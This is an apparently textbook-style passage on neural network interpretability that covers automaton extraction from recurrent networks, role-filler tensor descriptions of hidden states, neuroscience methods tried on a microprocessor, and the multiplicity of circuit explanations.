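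The automaton we get depends on how we group the hidden states. Suppose we divide the counting network's states only by whether h₁ is above 1.5, which puts (0, 0) and (1, 0) in one group. If we use the starting state (0, 0) to fill in that group's row of the table, its output is 0 and both inputs lead back to the same group. The automaton has a single state and rejects every string. If we cut h₁ at 0.5 instead, the automaton accepts every string containing at least one 1. Neither automaton computes parity. Cutting both units at 0.5 gives the three groups in the table.

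In 1996, Christian Omlin and Lee Giles divided each unit's range into equal intervals, which worked for networks with eight hidden units. With 50 units, even two intervals per unit produce more than 10¹⁵ regions. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tried the method on larger networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017). After 1,000 seconds, the automata extracted this way were still incomplete and often had over 60,000 states. When an automaton gave an answer, it usually agreed with the network more than 99% of the time, but perhaps only because nearly every hidden state had its own region.

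### Learning the automaton from queries

Weiss and colleagues therefore used L* instead of fixing the groups in advance. This algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a string is in the language, and a program can answer it by running the network on that string. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it isn't, the answer must include a counterexample, which is a string the automaton misclassifies.

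For the parity network, L* first tries the empty string, "0" and "1". The outputs are 0, 0 and 1, so "1" must lead to a different state from the empty string. L* then tries "10" and "11", which give 1 and 0. These five outputs are enough for it to propose the two-state automaton, before it has used any of the network's hidden states.

Equivalence queries are harder, because nobody can test every string. Here the hidden states help. The program starts with all of them in one group. It then explores the network and the proposed automaton side by side, noting which automaton state goes with which group. Two kinds of conflict can arise:

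- The network and the automaton disagree about a string. That string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to correct the automaton.
- One group goes with two different automaton states. The program takes a string leading to each state and adds the same ending to both, chosen so that the automaton accepts one and rejects the other. It then runs the network on both. If the automaton is wrong about either string, that string is a counterexample. If it is right about both, the group was too coarse, and the program splits it.

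In the parity network, the empty string and "1" start in the same group but lead to different automaton states. The network also gives them different outputs, so the automaton is right to distinguish them, and the program separates (1, 0) from (0, 0). If (2, 1) ends up in the same group as (1, 0), the same check separates those two.

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on gated recurrent networks with hidden layers of 50, 100 or 500 units, each trained to imitate a random ten-state automaton with three input symbols. Eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and the other had 155. Each extraction took at most 30 seconds. On random strings of 1,000 symbols, the automata matched their networks 99.9% of the time on average, although the strings used to check the networks' training had at most 28 symbols.

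### Errors behind perfect scores

The method also found faults in networks that had seemed perfect. One gated recurrent network was trained to accept strings of letters and brackets if every opening bracket had a matching closing one. It classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, including some with brackets nested 11 deep. L* proposed automata that handled brackets up to a certain depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one level. Then the search found a string with unbalanced brackets that the network accepted. The extracted automaton was almost correct for balanced brackets, and the researchers concluded that the network had learned accidental patterns in its training data.

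Other search methods missed this. When Weiss and colleagues looked for counterexamples among random strings, the automaton reached a depth of only two in 400 seconds. Dividing the hidden states into up to 100 clusters chosen in advance produced automata that roughly handled a depth of three but accepted some unbalanced strings.

An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the L* search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The test strings came from the same generator as the training strings, so they were unlikely to reveal this kind of fault. But the search never produced a usable automaton for this network. After about three minutes, it proposed one with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings, and its next attempt ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues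 suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

### Does the automaton belong to the network or the observer?

*Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1994) raises an objection that applies to any method that groups continuous states. By the standard definition, two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs, and hidden states that are close together may not meet this condition. In one of the paper's examples, the state is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at each step, with 1 subtracted whenever the result reaches 1. The output is A if the state is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C if it is higher.

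Suppose one run starts at 0.100 and another at 0.101. The gap between their states doubles at each step, but their outputs agree for seven steps. At the eighth, the states are 0.600 and 0.856, so the outputs are B and C. Smaller groups of states would only delay this difference. An automaton that put both starting points in one state would seem to move at random, although the rule is deterministic. Kolen also gives a recurrent network with three state units that behaves this way. He started it from 1,000 states within 0.01 of a single point, and after 50 steps they had spread across the network's whole range.

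His other argument is that the kind of grammar needed to describe a system depends on how an observer labels its behaviour. In his example, an observer watches a white dot on a spinning wheel and records at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. At any fixed speed, each run of "right" and the following run of "left" differ in length by at most one. Kolen collects such pairs of runs from wheels turning at many different speeds. A machine that recognises all of them has to count without limit, which no finite automaton can do. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the resulting language needs an even more powerful kind of grammar, although the wheels are the same. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias makes a network equivalent to a finite automaton.

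The wheel is a weaker argument against extraction from a network trained to accept or reject strings. The network's own output supplies the "accept" and "reject" labels, so the observer chooses only how to group the hidden states. A poor grouping can still produce a wrong automaton, as it did in the two parity examples, but those errors are easy to detect. The network accepts "1", which one of the automata rejects, and rejects "11", which the other accepts.

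The method of Weiss and colleagues goes further because it applies the definition that Kolen insists on. It splits a group only when the network gives different answers after the same ending. Two researchers who start with different groupings should therefore get the same automaton, if the search finishes and misses no disagreement. The search can miss one, as it did in an LSTM experiment where it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

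Agreement on strings of 1,000 symbols is good evidence against the argument about nearby states. If small differences grew as they do in Kolen's example and affected the output, the automata would have stopped agreeing with the networks long before the end of the strings. The evidence is much weaker for balanced brackets. Nearly every long random string is unbalanced, so an automaton that rejected everything would agree with an accurate network on almost all of them.

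Whether small differences grow depends on the network. In the one-bit tanh unit, they shrink around each attractor, so two discrete states describe the unit well. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, report that networks trained to imitate automata can do worse on long strings, and attribute this to unstable internal states. Das and Mozer built the grouping into training. Their network represents its hidden state as one of a limited set of discrete states plus noise, and learns to recover the discrete state.

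Kolen makes an exception for engineers who want an automaton and will then discard the network. An automaton may also help people find a network's faults even if it doesn't describe the network exactly. *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) groups the hidden states of a text classifier into a state machine and labels each state with typical words and phrases. In a study with 28 programmers, those who used DeepSeer identified the causes of wrong predictions more accurately than those who used LIME, a popular tool that explains one prediction at a time.

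### Sums of roles and fillers

An automaton treats each state as a single item with no parts. This becomes impractical when a network has to remember a list. To read up to six letters and write them backwards, a network must distinguish about 321 million possible lists, and an automaton would need a separate state for each.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe such hidden states with a formula instead. They treat a list as a set of fillers (the letters), each paired with a role (its position). Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r, and the hidden state is

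h = W Σ (fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. W and b turn the sum of these products into a vector of the right length.

Suppose the fillers A, B and C are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The list CA becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and AC becomes (1, 3). Adding the fillers without roles would give 4 for both lists and lose the order. If W then replaces the two entries with their sum and difference, CA becomes (4, 2) and AC becomes (4, −2). Neither entry stands for a single letter any more, but the whole list can still be recovered from the vector.

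To test the formula on a trained network, the researchers adjust f, r, W and b to match the real hidden states as closely as possible. They then replace the hidden state with the formula's result and run the rest of the network. The score is the share of new lists for which the entire output is still correct.

They trained ten gated recurrent networks to reverse lists. The formula scored at least 99.98% for every network when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends. Counting only from the right worked almost as well, but counting only from the left worked badly, as did giving every letter the same role. Defining each letter's role by its two neighbours also worked less well than counting from both ends, even though it gives 729 roles instead of 21, so the success of the two-ended roles doesn't come simply from having more numbers to adjust. The two-ended roles also worked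 for feed-forward networks and transformers, and for copying and interleaving lists, with an average score of at least 97.3% in every case.

The researchers also found this structure in seven language models and studied one of them, GPT-OSS-20b, in more detail on six tasks, including arithmetic, logic, predicting the output of short programs and rewriting sentences. They replaced the model's vectors for the variable parts of the input at every layer, using roles designed for each task, such as "adjective describing the object". Average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the model's own on all six tasks.

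The formula also predicts how to edit a hidden state. Changing CA into BA in the small example means subtracting the vector for "C is first", (3, 3), from (4, 2) and adding the one for "B is first", (2, 2), which gives (3, 1), the vector for BA. Such edits worked almost perfectly in the networks that handled letters. In GPT-OSS, 31 kinds of edit succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. Changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject worked 98% of the time. Editing only the vectors of the token concerned worked nearly as well for changing a filler but much less well for changing a role, so information about structure seems to be spread over several tokens.

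McCoy and colleagues tested whether the networks combined roles and fillers systematically by fitting the formula without certain pairs, such as C in third position, and then applying it to lists that contained them. In most cases the formula did much better than the best possible guess would if the network used an unrelated code for each pair. The exceptions were the transformers trained to interleave lists and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. For networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order doesn't matter, the formula fitted well with the same role for every letter.

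Kolen's worry about the observer applies here too, because the researcher has to propose the roles. A poor fit rules out some proposals, but several can fit the same network. If a network used only positions from the left, two-ended roles would fit it just as well. McCoy and colleagues also trained a separate decoder to recover complex sentences from GPT-OSS's vector for the final full stop. At the middle layer, the decoder got 71% of sentences completely right from the real vectors and 96% from the formula's versions. They take this as evidence that the model has a symbolic structure but realises it imperfectly. However, they compute the formula's versions from the actual words and positions, so the formula may also have restored details that the real vectors had partly lost.

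### Behaviour that fits neither form

Some networks compute with quantities that neither a list of states nor a list of symbols describes well. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén discuss recurrent networks that learned to predict languages no finite automaton can process. One such language consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A single linear unit can keep count by adding 1 for each a and subtracting 1 for each b. An automaton needs another state for every additional a it must count, and its table doesn't state the general rule that each a adds one. A list of letters and positions would also be misleading, since the unit stores only a total.

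Networks that add up positive and negative words have the same problem. An automaton with the states "positive", "neutral" and "negative" would lose the running total, so it couldn't predict how many negative words it takes to reverse a judgement. In principle, the role and filler formula can include continuous values and weighted blends, but McCoy and colleagues tested it only with separate symbols. For the networks trained to imitate hidden Markov models, a state machine with random transitions could reproduce the outputs but would omit the build-up of noise that triggers each switch.

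The role and filler formula describes a hidden state but not how the network produces it. McCoy and colleagues say they don't claim that networks compute the products in the formula. The formula also doesn't account for the edits to GPT-OSS that failed, which were about one in ten. The researchers think these departures from exact symbols could be noise, or could help a network combine strict rules with the looser statistical patterns of language.

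## When does an account of hidden units explain behaviour?

People call both extracted automata and unit labels explanations, but they answer different questions. An extracted automaton can predict a network's outputs without describing what its units do, and a correct label for a unit may not be enough to predict any output. The table lists four such questions, with answers for the counting network, where h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the output is h₁ − 2h₂.

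| kind of explanation | question | answer |
|---|---|---|
| naming | What does h₂ represent? | "Both inputs are on" |
| mechanism | How does the network get 0 for (1, 1)? | h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, and the output weights of 1 and −2 make them cancel |
| prediction | What will it output for (2, 0)? | 0 |
| origin | Why does it have this solution? | Someone chose the weights by hand |

An account that answers one question well can mislead about another. The label for h₂ is right for the task's four inputs but can be wrong for others. For (2, 0), the second input is off, so someone relying on the label would expect h₂ to be 0 and the output to be 2. In fact, h₂ is 1 and the output is 0.

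*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) takes its definition of a mechanism from the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen. On this definition, a mechanism performs its function through its parts, their operations, and their organisation. A list of labels for hidden units covers the parts and perhaps their operations, but not their organisation.

Some questions are about why training produced particular hidden units. Theiss and colleagues, for example, trained networks on exclusive-or and got more than twice as many difference networks as counting networks, and inspecting the finished weights won't show why. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. They compare it to physics and interpretability to biology. Learning mechanics mainly aims to predict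 coarse statistics, so it might one day explain why one type of solution is more common, but probably not why unit 150 of a particular network detects airplanes.

### Is a working network a theory?

Bullinaria's network read all its training words aloud correctly. Psychologists who build such models hope to learn how people read, but McCloskey (1991) argued in *Networks and Theories* that connectionist networks (neural networks used as models of the mind) are neither theories nor simulations of theories. He accepted that they may help researchers develop theories. The reading network's weights were set by training, so a psychologist who has trained it still has to explain how it reads, as well as how people do.

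Mark Seidenberg replied in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993) that researchers can use networks either to implement a theory they already have or to look for a small set of general principles that apply in many domains. In the second case, the explanation comes from the principles, not from the weights of one network. Goldsmith (1998) used this distinction against a later critic, who in his view was asking for a "descriptive" theory, a systematic account of a set of findings, when connectionists were offering an "explanatory" one. This reply works only if the principles rule out some possible results. A principle that would fit the reading network equally well if it had trouble with "gave" and not with "pint" wouldn't explain why "pint" is hard.

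Berkeley suggests comparing many networks. If every network that learns a task detects the same properties of the input, people may detect them too. Psychologists can test this in experiments, and can also check whether a network resembles people on tasks it wasn't trained on. But the exclusive-or networks fell into six types, so networks may not all detect the same properties even when the task is tiny. Berkeley also admits that his proposal needs a reliable way to find out what hidden units detect, and he cites McCloskey on how controversial that is.

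### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Methods for finding out what units do are hard to evaluate because nobody has the right answers for a brain or a large trained network. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in several early home computers. A simulation gives the state of each of its 3,510 transistors while the chip starts up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*. Yuri Lazebnik had explored a similar idea in an earlier essay on whether a biologist could fix a radio. As Brown (2014) retells it in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, the biologist collects a hundred radios, snips one transistor out of each and listens for a change in the sound.

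| method | what it found | what it missed |
|---|---|---|
| remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 stopped one or two | these transistors do general jobs, such as adding, and none is specialised for a game |
| relate each transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | a few transistors with a strong preference | the five examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
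| group transistors by their wiring | several "types", including one that stores information | the chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | some true influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator | the accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall* |
| reduce all activity to six components | components that follow the clock and the read-write signal | how the chip carries out instructions |

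An engineer would explain the chip by its modules. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then either moves numbers between stores called registers or sends them to a unit that adds them. That unit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy.

Jonas and Kording had trouble explaining the chip even though they could record and remove any transistor. Complete access, often cited as the great advantage of artificial networks over brains, was therefore not enough. Their interventions were crude, because they removed a transistor and checked whether the game still started. They suggest that removals would have told them more if the chip had repeated a single operation. Activation patching comes closer to isolating an operation, because it compares two inputs that differ in one respect. On the chip,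 one could run 1 + 1 and 1 + 0 and copy the state of one wire from the first run into the second. If the next digit of the sum changed, that wire would probably hold the carried 1.

Such an experiment requires a guess about what to look for, as did the experiments on Othello-GPT. Jonas and Kording think that testing the right hypothesis about a system would be fairly easy, but that there are too many candidates. Trained networks may be harder to explain than the chip in one way, because engineers designed the chip in modules, while training only has to reduce the error. Jonas and Kording also warn against generalising from processors to brains, and the same caution applies to neural networks. Their failures on the chip show that a method can give a tidy but misleading result, but not how often this happens with neural networks.

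### Many accounts of one network

Causal tests can also accept several accounts of the same network. Put the counting and difference networks side by side and add their outputs:

y = h₁ − 2h₂ + g₁ + g₂

The outputs for the four inputs are 0, 2, 2 and 0, so the network computes exclusive-or if we count any output above 0.5 as "true". It still gives the right answers if we delete the pair g₁ and g₂, or if we delete the pair h₁ and h₂ instead. The network therefore contains two circuits that each compute exclusive-or perfectly, using different methods. Of the 15 ways to keep at least one of the four units, six give the right answer for every input.

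Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted alternative explanations of a trained exclusive-or network with two hidden layers of three units. They found 85 circuits that still gave every answer correctly after they deleted the rest of the network. On average, they could read a circuit's units as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", in 535.8 ways that fitted the activations, for a total of 45,543 readings across all the circuits.

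They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for groups of units that could stand for its intermediate steps. They tested each mapping by activation patching, which replaces a group's activations with those from another input. The network's output should then match what the algorithm would produce if the corresponding step took its value from that input. The share of outputs that match is the interchange intervention accuracy. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 mappings that scored 100%, including some for each algorithm.

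Larger networks allowed more accounts. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of accounts, perhaps because the network had fewer spare units.

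The number of circuits overstates the uncertainty, because a circuit is counted if it works alone, even if the rest of the network also works without it. In the four-unit network above, neither pair would pass a test of completeness, and the right account is that the network uses both. Méloux and colleagues consider requiring a causal reason for everything an account leaves out. But the 159 mappings had already passed an intervention test, and preferring the simplest account didn't single one out either.

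Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to language models:

- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models, an open family of language models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It found circuits with different parts that were functionally interchangeable.
- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis. Its circuits also differed, but they were not interchangeable.
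- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups that a demonstration would report. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

The choice of examples also matters. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that using different examples of the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit.

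Separately trained recurrent networks can also perform a task equally well while relying on different numbers of hidden units. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 gated networks on running parity, and all reached 100% accuracy. For each network, it found the smallest set of hidden units that carried the parity, meaning that replacing their activations with those from another input had the expected effect more than 90% of the time. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Some of these differences depend on the 90% cut-off, since the size of a network's set could change during training while its accuracy didn't.

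### Can any network match any algorithm?

Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms to groups of whole units. Because information may lie along directions in activation space, other researchers first pass a layer's activations through an alignment map, a reversible function that turns them into new variables. They swap some of these variables between two inputs, then reverse the map to produce activations for the rest of the network. In distributed alignment search, researchers usually look for this map among rotations.

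Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for its task. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. No two inputs give any layer the same activations.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
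4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that a layer's activations identify the input. The map can then act as a lookup table that identifies the input, computes the algorithm's step itself and, after a swap, returns activations that lead to the required answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The counting network breaks the second assumption because (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same hidden activations, so no map can align its hidden layer with an algorithm that first checks whether x₁ is on. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second assumption if one ignores rounding.

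In practice, nonlinear maps can align an algorithm with a network that can't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The candidate algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded the order of the names. Of the four Pythia sizes tested, only the two largest learned this task, yet nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The maps must therefore have produced the alignment themselves, as an overly powerful probe can.

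The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own during training, while a complex nonlinear map was nearly perfect even before training. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, so the results can't be used to prove that they do. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stored a variable with a causal role nonlinearly. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store information nonlinearly.

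*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too, using a neuron that has no effect on the output. Suppose a layer holds two numbers. The first is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and it determines the verb. The second is −2 or 2 depending on the subject's gender and affects nothing. Two singular subjects that differ only in gender then have the values (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). Patching from the first into the second along the direction (1, 1), scaled to length 1, adds (2, 2) and gives (1, 0). This makes the verb plural, so gender appears to control the verb even though the model never uses it.

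Another reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those it was trained on. In the task about names, Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained only new names. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

One can also judge an account by its usefulness. Méloux and colleagues suggest that if an account lets people predict and control behaviour, it may not matter that other accounts exist. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that posit different things and predict the same results. Judging accounts by usefulness is reasonable as long as competing accounts lead people to the same actions, but they may not. Someone who believed that the four-unit network computed exclusive-or with h₁ and h₂ alone might remove those units to disable it, and the network would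 still give the right answers. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable.

### Are circuits consistent and specific?

A circuit should also recur across examples of the same task and differ from the circuits for other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured both properties in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic, science questions and the task about names.

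For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated the importance of every part of the model and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of those circuits. They did this once for large components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and once for individual MLP neurons. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost by zeroing a task's own circuit, minus the average accuracy lost by zeroing another task's circuit.

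| | large components | neurons |
|---|---|---|
| parts per model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| median reuse, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| specificity gap, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of large components were consistent but hardly specific. For example, removing the circuit for addition damaged other tasks about as much as removing those tasks' own circuits. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks that probably do general work. Circuits of neurons were specific but inconsistent, and circuits of autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani tried in one model, behaved similarly.

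Neurons were reused much less than components at every circuit size tested, from 1% to 30%. So the gap doesn't depend on taking a fixed 10%, though that choice may lower reuse by filling each example's circuit with neurons that barely matter. The few neurons that recurred were important for most tasks, but zeroing them left accuracy unchanged on the task about names.

The two ways of estimating importance, integrated gradients and RelP, also disagreed about which parts belonged to a circuit. The overlap between two circuits is the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in either. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits had an overlap of only 0.23, whereas the circuits from integrated gradients for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. So the choice of method could affect a circuit more than the choice of task did.

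Li and Subramani suggest that shared components may be a strength of the model, which can apply the same operations to many problems. If so, the components are worth studying, but an account of them won't explain how the model does addition in particular.

### From the parts to the whole

Even if every unit had one correct label, the labels might not predict what the units do together. Keep h₁ and h₂ exactly as they are, so that h₁ still counts the ones and h₂ still detects when both inputs are on, and change only the output weights:

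| output | values for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | function |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ − 2h₂ | 0, 1, 1, 0 | exclusive-or |
| h₁ − h₂ | 0, 1, 1, 1 | or |
| h₂ | 0, 0, 0, 1 | and |

In the recurrent version, h₁ − h₂ makes the network switch to 1 at the first 1 it receives and stay there, instead of computing running parity. The two cases have the same labels but different organisation.

In a network this small, reading the weights solves the problem. In a large one, small errors in the descriptions can add up. Suppose 10,000 neurons influence the choice between two words, and each description gives its neuron's contribution with an error equal to 1% of the winning word's lead. If the errors are independent, they typically add up to about √10,000 × 1%, or 100% of the lead, which is enough to change the answer. If they are all in the same direction, they add up to 100 times the lead.

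Units can also interact. Let Δ be the change in the output after an ablation. The interaction between units a and b is then

I(a, b) = Δ(a and b) − Δ(a) − Δ(b)

In the network with two copies of h₂, ablating either copy alone has no effect but ablating both does, so their interaction for (1, 1) is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. Larger groups can have interactions that don't appear in any pair within them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* tested all 16,384 subsets of 14 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small, but a circuit of 200 neurons has about 10⁶⁰ subsets, which is too many to test.

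Engineers avoid this problem on the microprocessor by describing modules. If they know that a group of transistors adds two numbers, they can predict its output without considering each transistor. Arora and colleagues' groups of neurons, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", are a step in this direction, but researchers still have to show that the groups can be used to predict the effects of combinations that weren't used to choose them. Researchers could test Nanda's worry about neurons that are harmless separately and dangerous together in the same way. They would write down the groups and their labels, then predict the output when two groups change at once before running the model.
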